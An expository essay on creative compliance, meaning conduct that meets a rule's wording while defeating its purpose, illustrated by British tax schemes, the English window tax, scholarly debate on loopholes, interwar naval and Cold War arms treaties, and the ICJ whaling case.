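# Obeying the Letter of a Rule and Defeating Its Purpose: What States and Firms Have Done, and What It Predicts for AI Rules

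## What does it mean to obey a rule's wording and defeat its purpose?

Creative compliance is conduct that satisfies the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. It appears wherever people or organisations have a reason to escape a rule and the means to study it closely, including in tax, company accounts, arms treaties, product tests and, more recently, rules on artificial intelligence. In the United Kingdom, for example, employers and employees pay national insurance contributions on wages. To save this cost, financial firms began to pay part of their staff's salaries as large bonuses in shares, on which no contributions were due. The government extended the charge to any payment in a "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms then paid the bonuses in fine wine, which staff could sell for cash at once but which was not traded on a recognised exchange.

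The wine bonuses example comes from Doreen McBarnet's *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001). McBarnet, a British scholar of law and society who made "creative compliance" a term of art, sorts the ways people respond to a tax bill. Some pay, willingly or under protest. Others fail to comply by inventing expenses or carrying undeclared cash abroad. In creative compliance, people with enough money or know-how have lawyers repackage their affairs so that the tax seems not to apply. This avoids the law's intended effect just as non-compliance does, but they can defend it as "not illegal".

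Another of McBarnet's cases shows how creative compliance differs from intended use, honest error and open breach. Domestic fuel in Britain was long free of value added tax (VAT), and a household that bought untaxed fuel used the exemption as Parliament meant it. When the government proposed to tax the fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, paid the VAT, reclaimed it as a commercial enterprise could, and sold the institution hot water, which carried no VAT. The scheme's designers knew what the tax was for, so this was not an honest error, as it would have been if a bookkeeper had misread the rate. They also had a legal argument for every step, so it was not an open breach, as falsifying the fuel bills would have been.

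Until a court decides, this kind of compliance is only a claim. The claim may rest on a bad argument, but McBarnet notes that it often succeeds because nobody contests it. Even a scheme that fails in court seldom brings the penalties or stigma of fraud, because its users misapplied the law rather than ignoring it. The distinction between these schemes and fraud is also less clear than advisers like to suggest. Australia's Commissioner of Taxation observed that competition among sellers of tax schemes had left some arrangements "edging to the fraudulent".

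### Why written rules leave room for it

Rule-makers often care about something that is hard to measure, so they regulate a proxy, something easier to measure that tends to go with it. *The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) describes two early English examples. Charles II's hearth tax of 1662 charged two shillings for every hearth and stove, and collectors had to enter the home to count them. Householders hated the intrusion. William III's window tax of 1696 avoided it, because an assessor could count windows from the street. Both were meant to tax wealth. A speaker in the House of Commons explained in 1850 that windows "were only assumed as the index of the value of houses".

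The number of windows in a house was a poor index of wealth. Adam Smith pointed out that a country house worth ten pounds a year in rent might have more windows than a London house worth five hundred. A rule based on such a proxy covers some people it should leave alone and misses others it should cover, so lawyers call it both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. The proxy becomes less accurate when people respond to the rule, since a householder can brick up a window without becoming any poorer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control, because people change the measure without changing the thing it stood for.

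Rules also set their limits in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour has its content before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed gets much of its content afterwards, when a judge considers what a driver did. The rule takes more work to write, because someone must choose the right number beforehand. The standard takes more work to use, because drivers have to guess what it allows and judges have to interpret it in each case. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs often, and people are more likely to conform to them because they can easily find out what is allowed. This also helps a firm that wants to get as close as it can to breaking a rule without doing so.

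Kaplow also treats the level of detail as a separate question. Rules and standards can both be crude or elaborate. When critics complain that rules fit their purposes badly, they are often comparing a crude rule with careful case-by-case judgment, and a more detailed rule might fit quite well. But its drafters would have to foresee the cases, and the drafters of a national insurance charge on traded commodities did not foresee wine.

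One might expect vague law to be the easiest to get round. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) puts vagueness and ambiguity, together with conflicts between rules, at the centre of its definition of a loophole. McBarnet found something different in interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators: exact definitions and thresholds were better material than vague ones. Her main example is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its group accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. Advisers built a company that met neither test:

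- A held the ordinary shares, 50 per cent of the total, and A's bank held the other 50 per cent as preference shares. A did not own more than half.
- A and the bank each appointed half of the directors. A did not control the composition of the board.
- Each of A's directors had two votes, and each of the bank's had one. A won every vote.

A could now borrow heavily through B and keep the debt out of its group accounts. In 1989 Parliament responded with a broad test of actual control, which it deliberately did not define further. Companies then formed joint ventures split 50-50 and said that neither partner exercised control. So broad standards are harder to get around than rules, but people still do it. McBarnet concludes that creative compliance needs both law that is open to argument and people who treat law as raw material to be worked on.

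### Five routes around a rule

The simplest way to obey a rule's wording and defeat its purpose is to *stay just under a threshold*. The person or state adjusts the measured quantity until it is on the favourable side of the line, and otherwise carries on as before.

In *changing category*, the activity stays much the same and its legal description changes. The orphan subsidiary is one case. Widen (2012), in *The Arbitrage of Truth*, gives another. The bank Lehman Brothers raised cash through repurchase agreements, which work like short-term loans, and reported them as sales, which hid up to $50 billion of debt. Widen, a former Wall Street lawyer, also retells a legend that senior associates passed on to their juniors. A Louisiana parish had an old law against gambling, and a casino's bond offering was due the next morning. A young lawyer solved the problem by describing the casino's business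 in the offering document as "gaming". Similar moves are common in business. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, cites Uber and other platform companies, which organised their businesses so that they could class their workers as non-employees.

*Using an exemption* means rearranging one's affairs to fit an exception that lawmakers wrote for somebody else. Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Texas Law Review, 2010) repeats an account of small Roman landowners who sold themselves into slavery, because slaves paid no tax, and kept farming the same fields under a landlord's protection. The emperor Valens outlawed the practice in 368. Leo Katz's *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong* (The Volokh Conspiracy) describes a milder modern case, in which lawyers advise clients near bankruptcy to move to a state with generous exemptions and turn their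 remaining assets into a house and a pension that creditors cannot touch.

*Performing for the test* is possible when an authority checks only at known times or under known conditions. Some English householders boarded up windows until the window-tax collector had gone. Some vehicle makers have used defeat devices, which weaken emission controls outside test conditions. This method is more likely than the others to break the rule outright, because it may involve concealment that the law explicitly forbids.

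*Moving to another entity or country* puts the activity where the rule does not apply. The university residences moved their fuel purchases into a company. North Sea oil employers avoided national insurance by transferring British staff to overseas agencies. According to Pollman, Facebook changed its terms so that less of its user data would fall under strict European privacy law.

A scheme may combine several routes. The boiler sale used a new entity and also turned a purchase of fuel into a purchase of water.

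### The window tax in numbers

The window tax shows the threshold route unusually precisely because its rates were simple and some local records survive. From 1747, householders with nine windows or fewer paid nothing. Those with 10 to 14 paid 6 pence on every window, including the first nine. The rate on every window rose to 9 pence at 15 windows and to a shilling (12 pence) at 20. Oates and Schwab give the top rate as starting above 20 windows in one place and at 20 in another. Starting at 20 matches the working-paper version of *The Window Tax* (Schwab and Oates, 2014) and fits the behaviour of householders, who stopped at 19.

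The occupant paid the tax, even when someone else owned the house, but landlords paid for tenement blocks. In the table, "d" stands for pence and "s" for shillings. Oates and Schwab found these shares among 496 houses between 1747 and 1757, most of them in Ludlow, a market town in Shropshire.

| Windows | Total tax | Added by the last window | Share of houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 18.8% |
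| 10 | 60d (5s) | 60d (5s) | 4.2% |
| 14 | 84d (7s) | 6d | 17.7% |
| 15 | 135d (11s 3d) | 51d (4s 3d) | 1.6% |
| 19 | 171d (14s 3d) | 9d | 6.5% |
| 20 | 240d (£1) | 69d (5s 9d) | 1.0% |

The tenth window cost 5 shillings a year in tax, the eleventh only 6 pence, and the twentieth 5 shillings and 9 pence. Average income at the time was a little under £20 a year, so the tenth window alone would have cost more than one per cent of it.

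Economists call such a jump a notch. Suppose a household would want more than nine windows even at an extra 6 pence each. To have them, it must also pay 6 pence on each of the first nine, which adds 54 pence a year. It will stop at nine if the additional windows, after subtracting their own cost and tax, are worth less to it than 54 pence a year. Households that care only a little about extra light will therefore choose exactly nine windows, and few households will choose ten.

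Houses did pile up just below the thresholds. In the sample, 18.8 per cent of houses had nine windows, while only 4.2 per cent had eight and the same share had ten. The three counts just below a threshold (9, 14 and 19) together account for 43 per cent of the houses. An excess like this on the favourable side of a threshold is called bunching.

A change in the law lets us test whether builders simply liked nine windows. In 1761 Parliament began to charge a shilling a window on houses with eight or nine windows, so an eighth window now added 8 shillings to the tax. In a second sample, of 170 houses in Wiltshire and Hampshire between 1761 and 1765, 27.4 per cent had exactly seven windows, while 5.1 per cent had six and 2.9 per cent had eight. In the earlier sample, only 3.0 per cent had seven. The two samples come from different counties, which weakens the comparison somewhat, but local taste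 in architecture is unlikely to follow the tax schedule. The historian Dorothy George reported that when Parliament extended the tax to seven-window houses in 1766, the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven windows fell by nearly two-thirds.

Bunching at a threshold shows that people responded to it, but not whether they did so lawfully. Oates and Schwab mention a study of French conscription records in which too few men were listed just above the minimum height of 1.57 metres and too many below it, presumably because somebody was misreporting. The window tax records raise the same doubt for the years before 1747, when householders routinely hid or temporarily boarded windows, put a few sacks of grain in a living room to pass it off as storage, or bribed the assessor. The act of 1747 set a fine of 20 shillings for each window that a householder blocked and later reopened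 without notice, which was 20 to 40 times the yearly tax on it. Oates and Schwab judge that false counts fell considerably after that. Most of the remaining bunching came from bricked-up windows and new houses with fewer windows, so legal avoidance had replaced some of the illegal evasion.

Avoiding the tax harmed the households that gave up windows, and it could harm other people too. Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households facing the first two thresholds and estimated that the tax cut the average house from 16.2 windows to 14.1. Nearly 30 per cent of the simulated households stopped at nine or fourteen because of the tax. For households at those two counts, the loss beyond the tax they paid equalled 62 per cent of that tax. Those that cut back to nine lost light and air, and the Treasury received nothing. These are rough figures from a simple model. A physician traced a typhus outbreak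 that killed 52 people in Carlisle in 1781 to a house where six poor families had walled up every window they could spare, though one reviewer of the study advised treating that diagnosis with caution.

### What holds avoidance back

A household that stopped at nine windows saved tax but had a darker house. Fleischer, a tax scholar, bases a general account of avoidance on trade-offs of this kind. He studies regulatory arbitrage, which he defines as changing the structure of a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its legal treatment. The term is broader than creative compliance because it includes practices that everyone tolerates, such as selling losing shares at the end of the year to reduce a tax bill. Fleischer writes that opportunities are everywhere, but that a scheme works only if its lawyers can get past five constraints: legal, transactional, professional, ethical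 and political.

His theory relies mainly on transaction costs, a term he uses broadly for the costs of finding partners, bargaining, drafting, monitoring and enforcing, and for the losses when managers serve themselves at the owners' expense. Without a regulatory reason to do otherwise, parties would choose the structure that keeps these costs low. Avoidance leads them to choose a different one. A company that needs cash might do best with a secured loan, but may instead package its assets and sell them to investors to make its balance sheet look better. One that would be better governed as a Delaware corporation may incorporate in Bermuda to save tax. The restructuring is worthwhile as long as the regulatory saving exceeds the added transaction costs and any business value the firm gives up. A regulator can therefore discourage avoidance without closing the gap in the wording, by making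 the compliant-looking structure more awkward to use.

The other constraints affect firms less evenly. Legal constraints include the doctrines that let tax courts disregard artificial steps. Professional constraints depend on what lawyers with a reputation to protect will endorse, but Fleischer's observations about these are mixed, since the large companies that can afford elite law firms use the more aggressive structures. Political constraints bind well-connected firms less, because those firms can bargain with congressional staff and agency lawyers over how a deal will be treated. On ethics, Fleischer recalls Theodore Roosevelt's 1905 complaint to Harvard's alumni that many of the best-paid lawyers devoted themselves to helping the very rich evade the law. When President Obama urged banks in 2010 to pay a new fee and leave their lawyers out of it, Fleischer thought it unlikely that they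 would.

Pollman adds two restraints from the technology industry. One is social licence, the public tolerance a company needs to keep operating. The other is that a country's laws and resources come bundled together, so a firm that leaves to escape one rule also gives up whatever else it valued there.

All this helps predict which firms will avoid tax. Fleischer cites research which found that aggressive tax planning raises a firm's value only where governance is strong and managers are under control. Established companies with good advisers can manage a convoluted structure but most start-ups cannot, so the savings go disproportionately to those who were already well placed. That matters for the argument over whether avoidance is wrong.

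### The dispute over whether it is wrong

Defenders of creative compliance usually start from the published text, because people can read a statute before they act but cannot know what was in the minds of the legislators who voted for it. When British courts began in the 1980s to judge tax schemes by their substance rather than their form, professional bodies of solicitors and accountants objected that the new approach was uncertain and retrospective and gave officials arbitrary power. The trade magazine Taxation (2009) made a related objection to a code of practice that asked banks to reach a "reasonable view of the spirit of the law". It argued that tax law does not always reflect what Parliament intended, so the spirit may be very hard to find.

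Courts have sometimes punished people for putting substance ahead of wording. In the Argyll case of 1981, company directors included a company they had not yet fully acquired in their group accounts. They argued that they already controlled it in substance and that including it made the accounts truer, but they were convicted. Advisers later cited the case in support of the orphan subsidiary. According to McBarnet, they reasoned that if directors must follow the legal definition of a subsidiary when it hides nothing, they must also follow it when it hides a great deal.

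McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), take the opposite side. They criticise formalism, the approach to law that favours precise rules, literal interpretation and the legal form of a transaction. Its defenders value it for providing certainty and restraining officials. McBarnet and Whelan reply that in practice it lets those with resources escape legal control, because avoiders need certainty about where a rule ends. Fleischer's findings on who avoids rules support them. The reliance argument sounds most persuasive when made for an ordinary taxpayer who reads the law and trusts it, but the orphan subsidiary was created by household-name companies that paid counsel to find a way past a definition. McBarnet concedes that the worry about uncertainty is genuine. She thinks avoiders caused much of that uncertainty, since legislators turned to broad principles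 only after people had abused the specific rules.

Widen extends the argument from tax to disclosure, where third parties rely on what is reported. He describes an "ethic of technical compliance", whose followers judge conduct solely by whether it fits the rules. On this view, Lehman's bankers did nothing wrong, and neither did the bankers who helped Greece mask its debts with derivatives. Yet statements that were each arguably correct gave investors a false picture. Ordinary fraudsters know they are breaking the law. Widen finds followers of this ethic more troubling because they may sincerely believe they have behaved well. Legal advice also protects them by making criminal intent hard to prove. Prosecutors have tended to avoid the problem. McBarnet (2006), in *After Enron will 'Whiter than White Collar Crime' Still Wash?*, suggests that the trials held after the energy company Enron collapsed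 may have been a missed opportunity, since they posed no direct legal challenge to creative compliance.

Katz, a professor of criminal law, thinks the debate rests on a mistake about where loopholes come from. His earlier book, *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996), concerns "avoision", conduct on the disputed line between avoidance and evasion. Larry Alexander's review of the book credits Katz with coining the word, but the Institute of Economic Affairs had published *Tax Avoision* in 1979. In one of Katz's stories, an actress wants to keep a rival away from an audition. Threatening to expose the rival's affairs would be blackmail, so she posts a letter about them to the rival's husband, timed to arrive during the audition, and tells the rival, who stays at home to intercept it. Katz holds that the actress has not committed blackmail, legally or morally. He argues that any morality that looks at more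 than consequences must care about the form of an act, and that a person who observes the form is safe even if she does so for a bad end. Alexander calls the claim wrong but important enough to take seriously.

Katz later addressed law more directly, disputing the usual view that loopholes exist because legislators cannot make a text fit its purpose exactly. He calls this view the mismatch theory, and his post on The Volokh Conspiracy offers counterexamples. Jesuit casuists advised a man forbidden to duel to take a walk where his enemy would be waiting, and then to defend himself. Believers who follow such advice can hardly think that God worded the commandment carelessly. Most people also feel better about misleading someone than about lying outright, although this distinction does not come from a badly worded statute.

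His alternative, in a second post, *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, comes from voting theory. Three equal groups of legislators might have to choose among a bill, an amended bill and the status quo.

- Group 1 prefers the amended bill to the bill, and the bill to the status quo.
- Group 2 prefers the bill to the status quo, and the status quo to the amended bill.
- Group 3 prefers the status quo to the amended bill, and the amended bill to the bill.

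Suppose two of a legislature's three groups prefer a bill to the status quo. If an opponent first moves an amendment, groups 1 and 3 adopt it, and then groups 2 and 3 reject the amended bill, so the status quo survives because of the order of the votes. Arrow's impossibility theorem, an economic result about combining rankings of three or more options, implies that no halfway reasonable voting system is free of this kind of weakness. *A Theory of Loopholes* (Katz, 2010) argues that a judge who weighs several criteria is in much the same position as a legislature that counts the votes of several groups, so nearly all law must be open to the same manoeuvre. It concludes that a lawyer who exploits a loophole deserves no more criticism than a shrewd parliamentarian. The majority that wanted the original bill has no better claim to represent the legislature's true will than the majorities that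 preferred something else.

The argument is strongest where a law is a bargain between groups that wanted different things, because there may then be no single purpose to defeat. It is much weaker where the purpose is on record. Members of Parliament knew that windows were a proxy for the value of houses, and the mismatch theory explains why householders bunched at nine windows and then at seven, without invoking voting cycles. *More Random Hypocrisy*, a post on Overcoming Bias, objects that Katz, like some psychologists of hypocrisy, treats the problem as mainly an accident of how decisions combine. The firms in McBarnet's interviews, however, deliberately searched for gaps and paid for the search.

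Even if loopholes are inevitable, using them may still be blameworthy and closing them may still be worthwhile. Fleischer agrees with Katz that avoidance is built into the legal system and that nobody can eliminate it, but he thinks lawmakers could constrain it much better than they do.

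## How did states get round treaties without breaking their wording?

States are harder to hold to a rule than taxpayers are. They usually negotiate the wording of their own obligations, so they know where the gaps are and sometimes insist on them. Few treaties let a court hear complaints, and governments can often leave a treaty. Most of Fleischer's constraints are therefore weak for states. An awkward structure is still a drawback, because a ship or missile designed to fit a definition may perform worse.

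### Versailles: a weight limit and a silence

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, left it six old battleships. Article 190, reprinted in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, allowed Germany to replace each one after 20 years with an armoured ship of no more than 10,000 tons. The newest battleships in other navies weighed about three times as much. Tonnage was a proxy for fighting power. At 10,000 tons, a designer could normally build a slow ship with heavy guns for coastal defence or a fast ship with light guns, but could not combine heavy guns with speed.

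The article did not limit guns, speed or range, so German designers concentrated on those. The *Deutschland*, begun in 1929 as the first of three sister ships, carried six 11-inch guns, while the largest new cruisers elsewhere had 8-inch guns. Diesel engines gave her a very long range, and welding saved weight in the hull. She could outgun almost any ship fast enough to catch her. Germany also used the design to bargain, offering to drop the ships in return for a place in the naval limits the other powers had agreed at Washington in 1922. France refused, and later built two fast battleships to counter the German ships.

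Germany also lied about the ships' weight, declaring 10,000 tons for each. The *Deutschland* displaced about 10,600 tons without fuel, and the *Admiral Graf Spee* more than 12,000. The false tonnage concealed a breach of Article 190, so unlike the choice of guns and engines, it was not creative compliance.

The second London naval treaty, of 1936, stopped its parties from building another *Deutschland* by banning the sizes in between. Article 4, in the copy at the National Library of New Zealand, barred new capital ships of the main type below 17,500 tons, and a 10,000-ton ship with guns above 8 inches belonged to that type. Germany accepted the same limits in a 1937 agreement with Britain. It was by then building the *Bismarck*, which it declared at 35,000 tons but which displaced more than 41,000.

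Versailles also restricted German artillery in detail and banned an air force, but its drafters did not mention rockets, which hardly anyone in 1919 regarded as a long-range weapon. The German army began a rocket programme around 1930 and hired the young engineer Wernher von Braun in 1932. The work led to the V-2, which Germany fired at London in 1944. The omission probably mattered less than popular accounts often suggest, because in the same years the army was secretly training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, which the treaty did forbid. It could have worked on rockets even if the treaty had banned them, although the loophole made the work safer to admit. The treaty's wording stopped mattering for Germany in March 1935, when Hitler announced an air force and conscription in open breach of it. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy did cover rockets, banning "self-propelled or guided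 missiles" by name.

### Washington and London: ships built to a definition

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the delegates disagreed so heatedly about smaller warships that they dropped any limit on the number or total tonnage of those ships. They kept only a ceiling for each ship of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, which they took from Britain's *Hawkins* class. A ship that exceeded either figure counted as a capital ship.

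All five navies then built cruisers up to that limit, which few earlier cruisers had approached. The window tax had held houses down to nine windows, but the naval limit also pushed ships up to it, because a navy that built smaller cruisers risked meeting larger ones. The aim stated in the treaty's preamble was to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament", and a race in big cruisers increased them. Still, the delegates had knowingly set no limit on the number of cruisers, so these ships were closer to intended use than to creative compliance. Some governments also cheated on the weight. Italy's *Zara* class and Japan's *Myōkō* class were roughly a thousand tons or more over the limit, while their governments went on declaring 10,000.

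According to Naval Gazing, the treaty's drafters limited aircraft carriers to ten 8-inch guns so that nobody could put a flight deck on a battleship and call it a carrier. They also let each power convert two hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. A U.S. Navy history calls these conversions a "perhaps unintended consequence", but the treaty expressly permitted them. The United States stretched that permission with *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which came to about 36,000 tons each. To justify the excess, the navy cited a clause that let governments add 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when they rebuilt existing ships.

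The drafters overlooked a simpler loophole. They defined a carrier as a ship above 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count towards a country's limit. Japan, whose limit was 81,000 tons, designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to exploit this and began building her in 1929. A year later the first London treaty redefined a carrier as a ship designed to carry aircraft "whatever its displacement", so the *Ryūjō* counted after all. Its Article 4, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also restricted the guns on carriers of 10,000 tons or less. The *Ryūjō*'s designers had added a second hangar to make so small a carrier useful, but this left her top-heavy, and the navy had to rebuild her.

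The London treaty also capped the total tonnage of cruisers for the United States, Britain and Japan, with separate limits for ships with guns above 6.1 inches and ships with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan had used up its allowance for big-gun cruisers, so it built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in turrets that it could later replace with 8-inch ones. It replaced them in 1939 and 1940, after its treaty obligations had expired, so neither the design nor the new guns broke the rule about guns. Japan did lie about the ships' tonnage, declaring 8,500 tons when they were much heavier. Britain and the United States responded by building large 6-inch cruisers of their own.

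Drafters could have foreseen the change of guns, because they had already done so for merchant ships. Article XIV of the Washington treaty (also at the National Library of New Zealand) forbade peacetime preparations to arm merchant ships, except for stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. The London treaty's cruiser categories depended only on the guns a ship carried at the time.

The London treaty also exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less from its totals, since small craft seemed harmless. Japan designed torpedo boats under that figure and gave them much of a destroyer's armament. In March 1934 one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm, and most of her crew died. The navy then had to check the stability of its other ships and remove weapons from the *Tomozuru*'s sister ships, so it gained very little from the exemption.

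The 1936 treaty limited new cruisers to 8,000 tons in response to the cruiser race. But Japan had walked out of the conference in January of that year and never signed. The negotiators had improved the definitions with each treaty, but by 1936 Japan, which had exploited them most, was no longer bound by them.

### SALT and START: what is a heavy missile?

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an interim agreement on offensive missiles in 1972. American planners worried most about large Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry several powerful warheads and destroy American missiles in their silos. Article II therefore barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for modern "heavy" ones, but it did not define how large a heavy missile was (NTI, *SALT I Interim Agreement*).

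The omission was deliberate. On the day of signature, the American delegation said it regretted that the Soviet side would not accept a common definition. It declared that the United States would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service, the Soviet SS-11. The American delegates had earlier withdrawn their proposed ban on missiles on mobile launchers and announced that deploying them would be "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement. The Soviet Union also made a unilateral statement, claiming a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more, and the United States rejected it. Neither government could create an obligation for the other through a unilateral statement.

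The Soviet Union soon deployed the SS-19 in rebuilt SS-11 silos. The new missile was considerably larger than the SS-11, had several times its throw-weight (the weight of warheads and related equipment a missile can carry) and could deliver six warheads. It was heavy by the American definition, but Moscow had never agreed to that definition. The deployment defeated what the Americans meant Article II to do without breaking any agreed clause. It is less clear that the deployment defeated a shared purpose, since the Soviet refusal to accept the definition had shown before signature that the two sides did not have one.

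The agreement had a second safeguard, a limit on the silos, but this was ambiguous too. The parties agreed not to increase silo dimensions "significantly" and took this to mean by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The text did not make clear whether a builder could increase both width and depth by that much. Widening a silo by 15 per cent increases its volume by about 32 per cent, because volume grows with the square of the diameter. Deepening it by 15 per cent as well brings the total increase to about 52 per cent. SALT II, signed in 1979, resolved this by capping the increase in volume at 32 per cent, however the builder divided it between width and depth.

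The United States and the Soviet Union took most of the decade to agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile. At Vladivostok in 1974, they settled on equal totals of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). They also agreed that no more than 1,320 of these could carry missiles with multiple, separately aimed warheads. A year later, an American paper filed with the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still listed the definition of a heavy missile as unresolved. The definition they eventually adopted used the SS-19 as the standard.

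| Agreement | Definition of a heavy ICBM | Effect on the SS-19 |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | None agreed | Soviet Union free to deploy it |
| SALT II, 1979 | Heavier, at launch or in throw-weight, than the heaviest light ICBM then deployed | Became the upper limit for "light" |
| START I, 1991 | Over 106,000 kg at launch, or over 4,350 kg throw-weight | Just within both limits |

The later treaties closed the gap that had allowed the SS-19 but let the Soviet Union keep the missile. Such compromises are common because the state that used a gap must agree to close it.

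SALT II also relied on criteria that satellites and radar could check. Its definition of a modern submarine missile, in San Diego State University's *SALT II* (1979), covered missiles on any submarine, "regardless of its type", if they were first flight-tested since 1965. If a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Each side could introduce one new type of light ICBM, and a change of more than 5 per cent in size or weight generally made a missile new. In 1985 the United States accused the Soviet Union of introducing a second new type, the SS-25. Moscow replied that it was a permitted modernisation of the old SS-13. No tribunal decided the dispute, which depended partly on how to measure the older missile's throw-weight. START I, the first treaty to reduce these arsenals, set out how to measure throw-weight.

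At least one of START I's apparent loopholes was intentional. The treaty counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, even if it could carry a dozen or more bombs. Both governments wanted this lenient count because slow bombers were less suited to a surprise attack than missiles, so a state that took advantage of it was acting as they had intended.

American critics tended to treat all disputed Soviet conduct as cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists new underground launch-control facilities among the alleged infractions and warns that legalistic defences can backfire if officials ignore the political context. The Soviet Union did break the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. It built one deep inland near Krasnoyarsk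 and falsely claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty permitted. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

### Whaling: when does research justify the catch?

Whaling is the only case here in which a court judged whether a state's conduct fitted an exemption. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, created by the 1946 whaling convention, voted to set commercial catch limits at zero. But Article VIII of the convention let a government license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it "thinks fit", and exempted this whaling from the other rules.

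Japan was at first exempt from the moratorium because it had objected in time. It withdrew the objection in 1986, under threat of American trade sanctions, according to Australia. In the first season it was bound by the moratorium, Japan began a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. The organisers sold the meat, as Article VIII allowed. Australia sued in 2010, calling the research a "guise" for commercial whaling. Japan answered that it had set out to collect data because the moratorium's supporters had themselves complained that the data were inadequate.

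The International Court of Justice's ruling in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) split Article VIII's phrase "for purposes of scientific research" into two questions. The first was whether Japan's programme, JARPA II, involved scientific research. Australia proposed four criteria, including peer review and the use of lethal methods only where nothing else would work. The judges declined to adopt them or write their own definition, and accepted that JARPA II was broadly research. The second question was whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. The judges answered it by asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. Japan had first argued that the court could intervene only if a decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith, but near the end of the hearings it accepted a test of objective reasonableness.

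The judges could apply this purpose test without determining what motivated Japan's officials. Australia had quoted a study group, commissioned by Japan's government in 1984, that recommended scientific whaling "in order to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean". Japan said Australia had taken such remarks out of context. Under the test, officials could have other motives, and the programme could raise money by selling meat, as long as the research alone justified the number of whales killed. The judges also did not have to decide whether the science was important or the methods were the best available.

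The judges spent most of their analysis on the sample sizes. Under JARPA II, Japan aimed to take about 850 minke whales a year, roughly twice the earlier target, as well as 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. It calculated the number needed for each research question with a standard formula that Australia accepted, but the results depended heavily on choices Japan made first. If 90 per cent of mature females were pregnant at the start, detecting a fall of 1.5 per cent required 663 whales a year over six years, or 87 a year over twelve. Over six years, detecting a fall of 1 per cent required 1,617 whales a year, and a fall of 2 per cent required 348. Japan seldom explained its choices in the research plan, and they consistently led to a figure of about 850. Australia argued that Japan had started from 850 and worked backwards, and the judges thought the lack of explanation supported this.

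| Species | Yearly target | Research period | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 6 years | About 450 a year on average; 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 12 years | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | 12 years | None |

The table shows why the larger minke catch was hard to defend. Japan said it needed more minke whales because it was now studying how the three species competed for food. Yet it had calculated that it needed at least 131 fin and 131 humpback whales a year to measure one central variable, the age at maturity. Its main ship could not haul the larger fin whales aboard, and Japan spared the humpbacks at the request of the commission's chair without changing the research plan. Japan also told the court that smaller catches could still produce useful results if the research took longer or accepted less accuracy, which made the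 original target look larger than the research required.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Japan could not produce a study of whether it might kill fewer whales and use more non-lethal methods. In a paper submitted in 2007, it called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's objectives. No single fact decided the case. The judges accepted that sabotage by protesters might partly explain the small catches, and they did not find lethal research unreasonable in itself.

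The court held by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had therefore broken the moratorium and two other whaling rules. It did not decide whether JARPA II was commercial whaling, because those rules applied to all whaling outside the exemption except aboriginal subsistence whaling. It found by thirteen votes to three that Japan had met its procedural duty to submit the plan for scientific review. Japan's claim to have obeyed the wording failed, but Japan had pursued it openly. Soviet whaling fleets, by contrast, killed roughly 180,000 whales between the late 1940s and the 1970s that they never reported.

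The court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits. It declined to forbid future unscientific permits, because the convention already did, but said it expected Japan to take account of its reasoning. Japan sent its ships south the next season but killed no whales, according to Mongabay's *Japan to relaunch whale hunts tomorrow, still insists it’s for ‘research’* (2015). It also designed a new programme, NEWREP-A.

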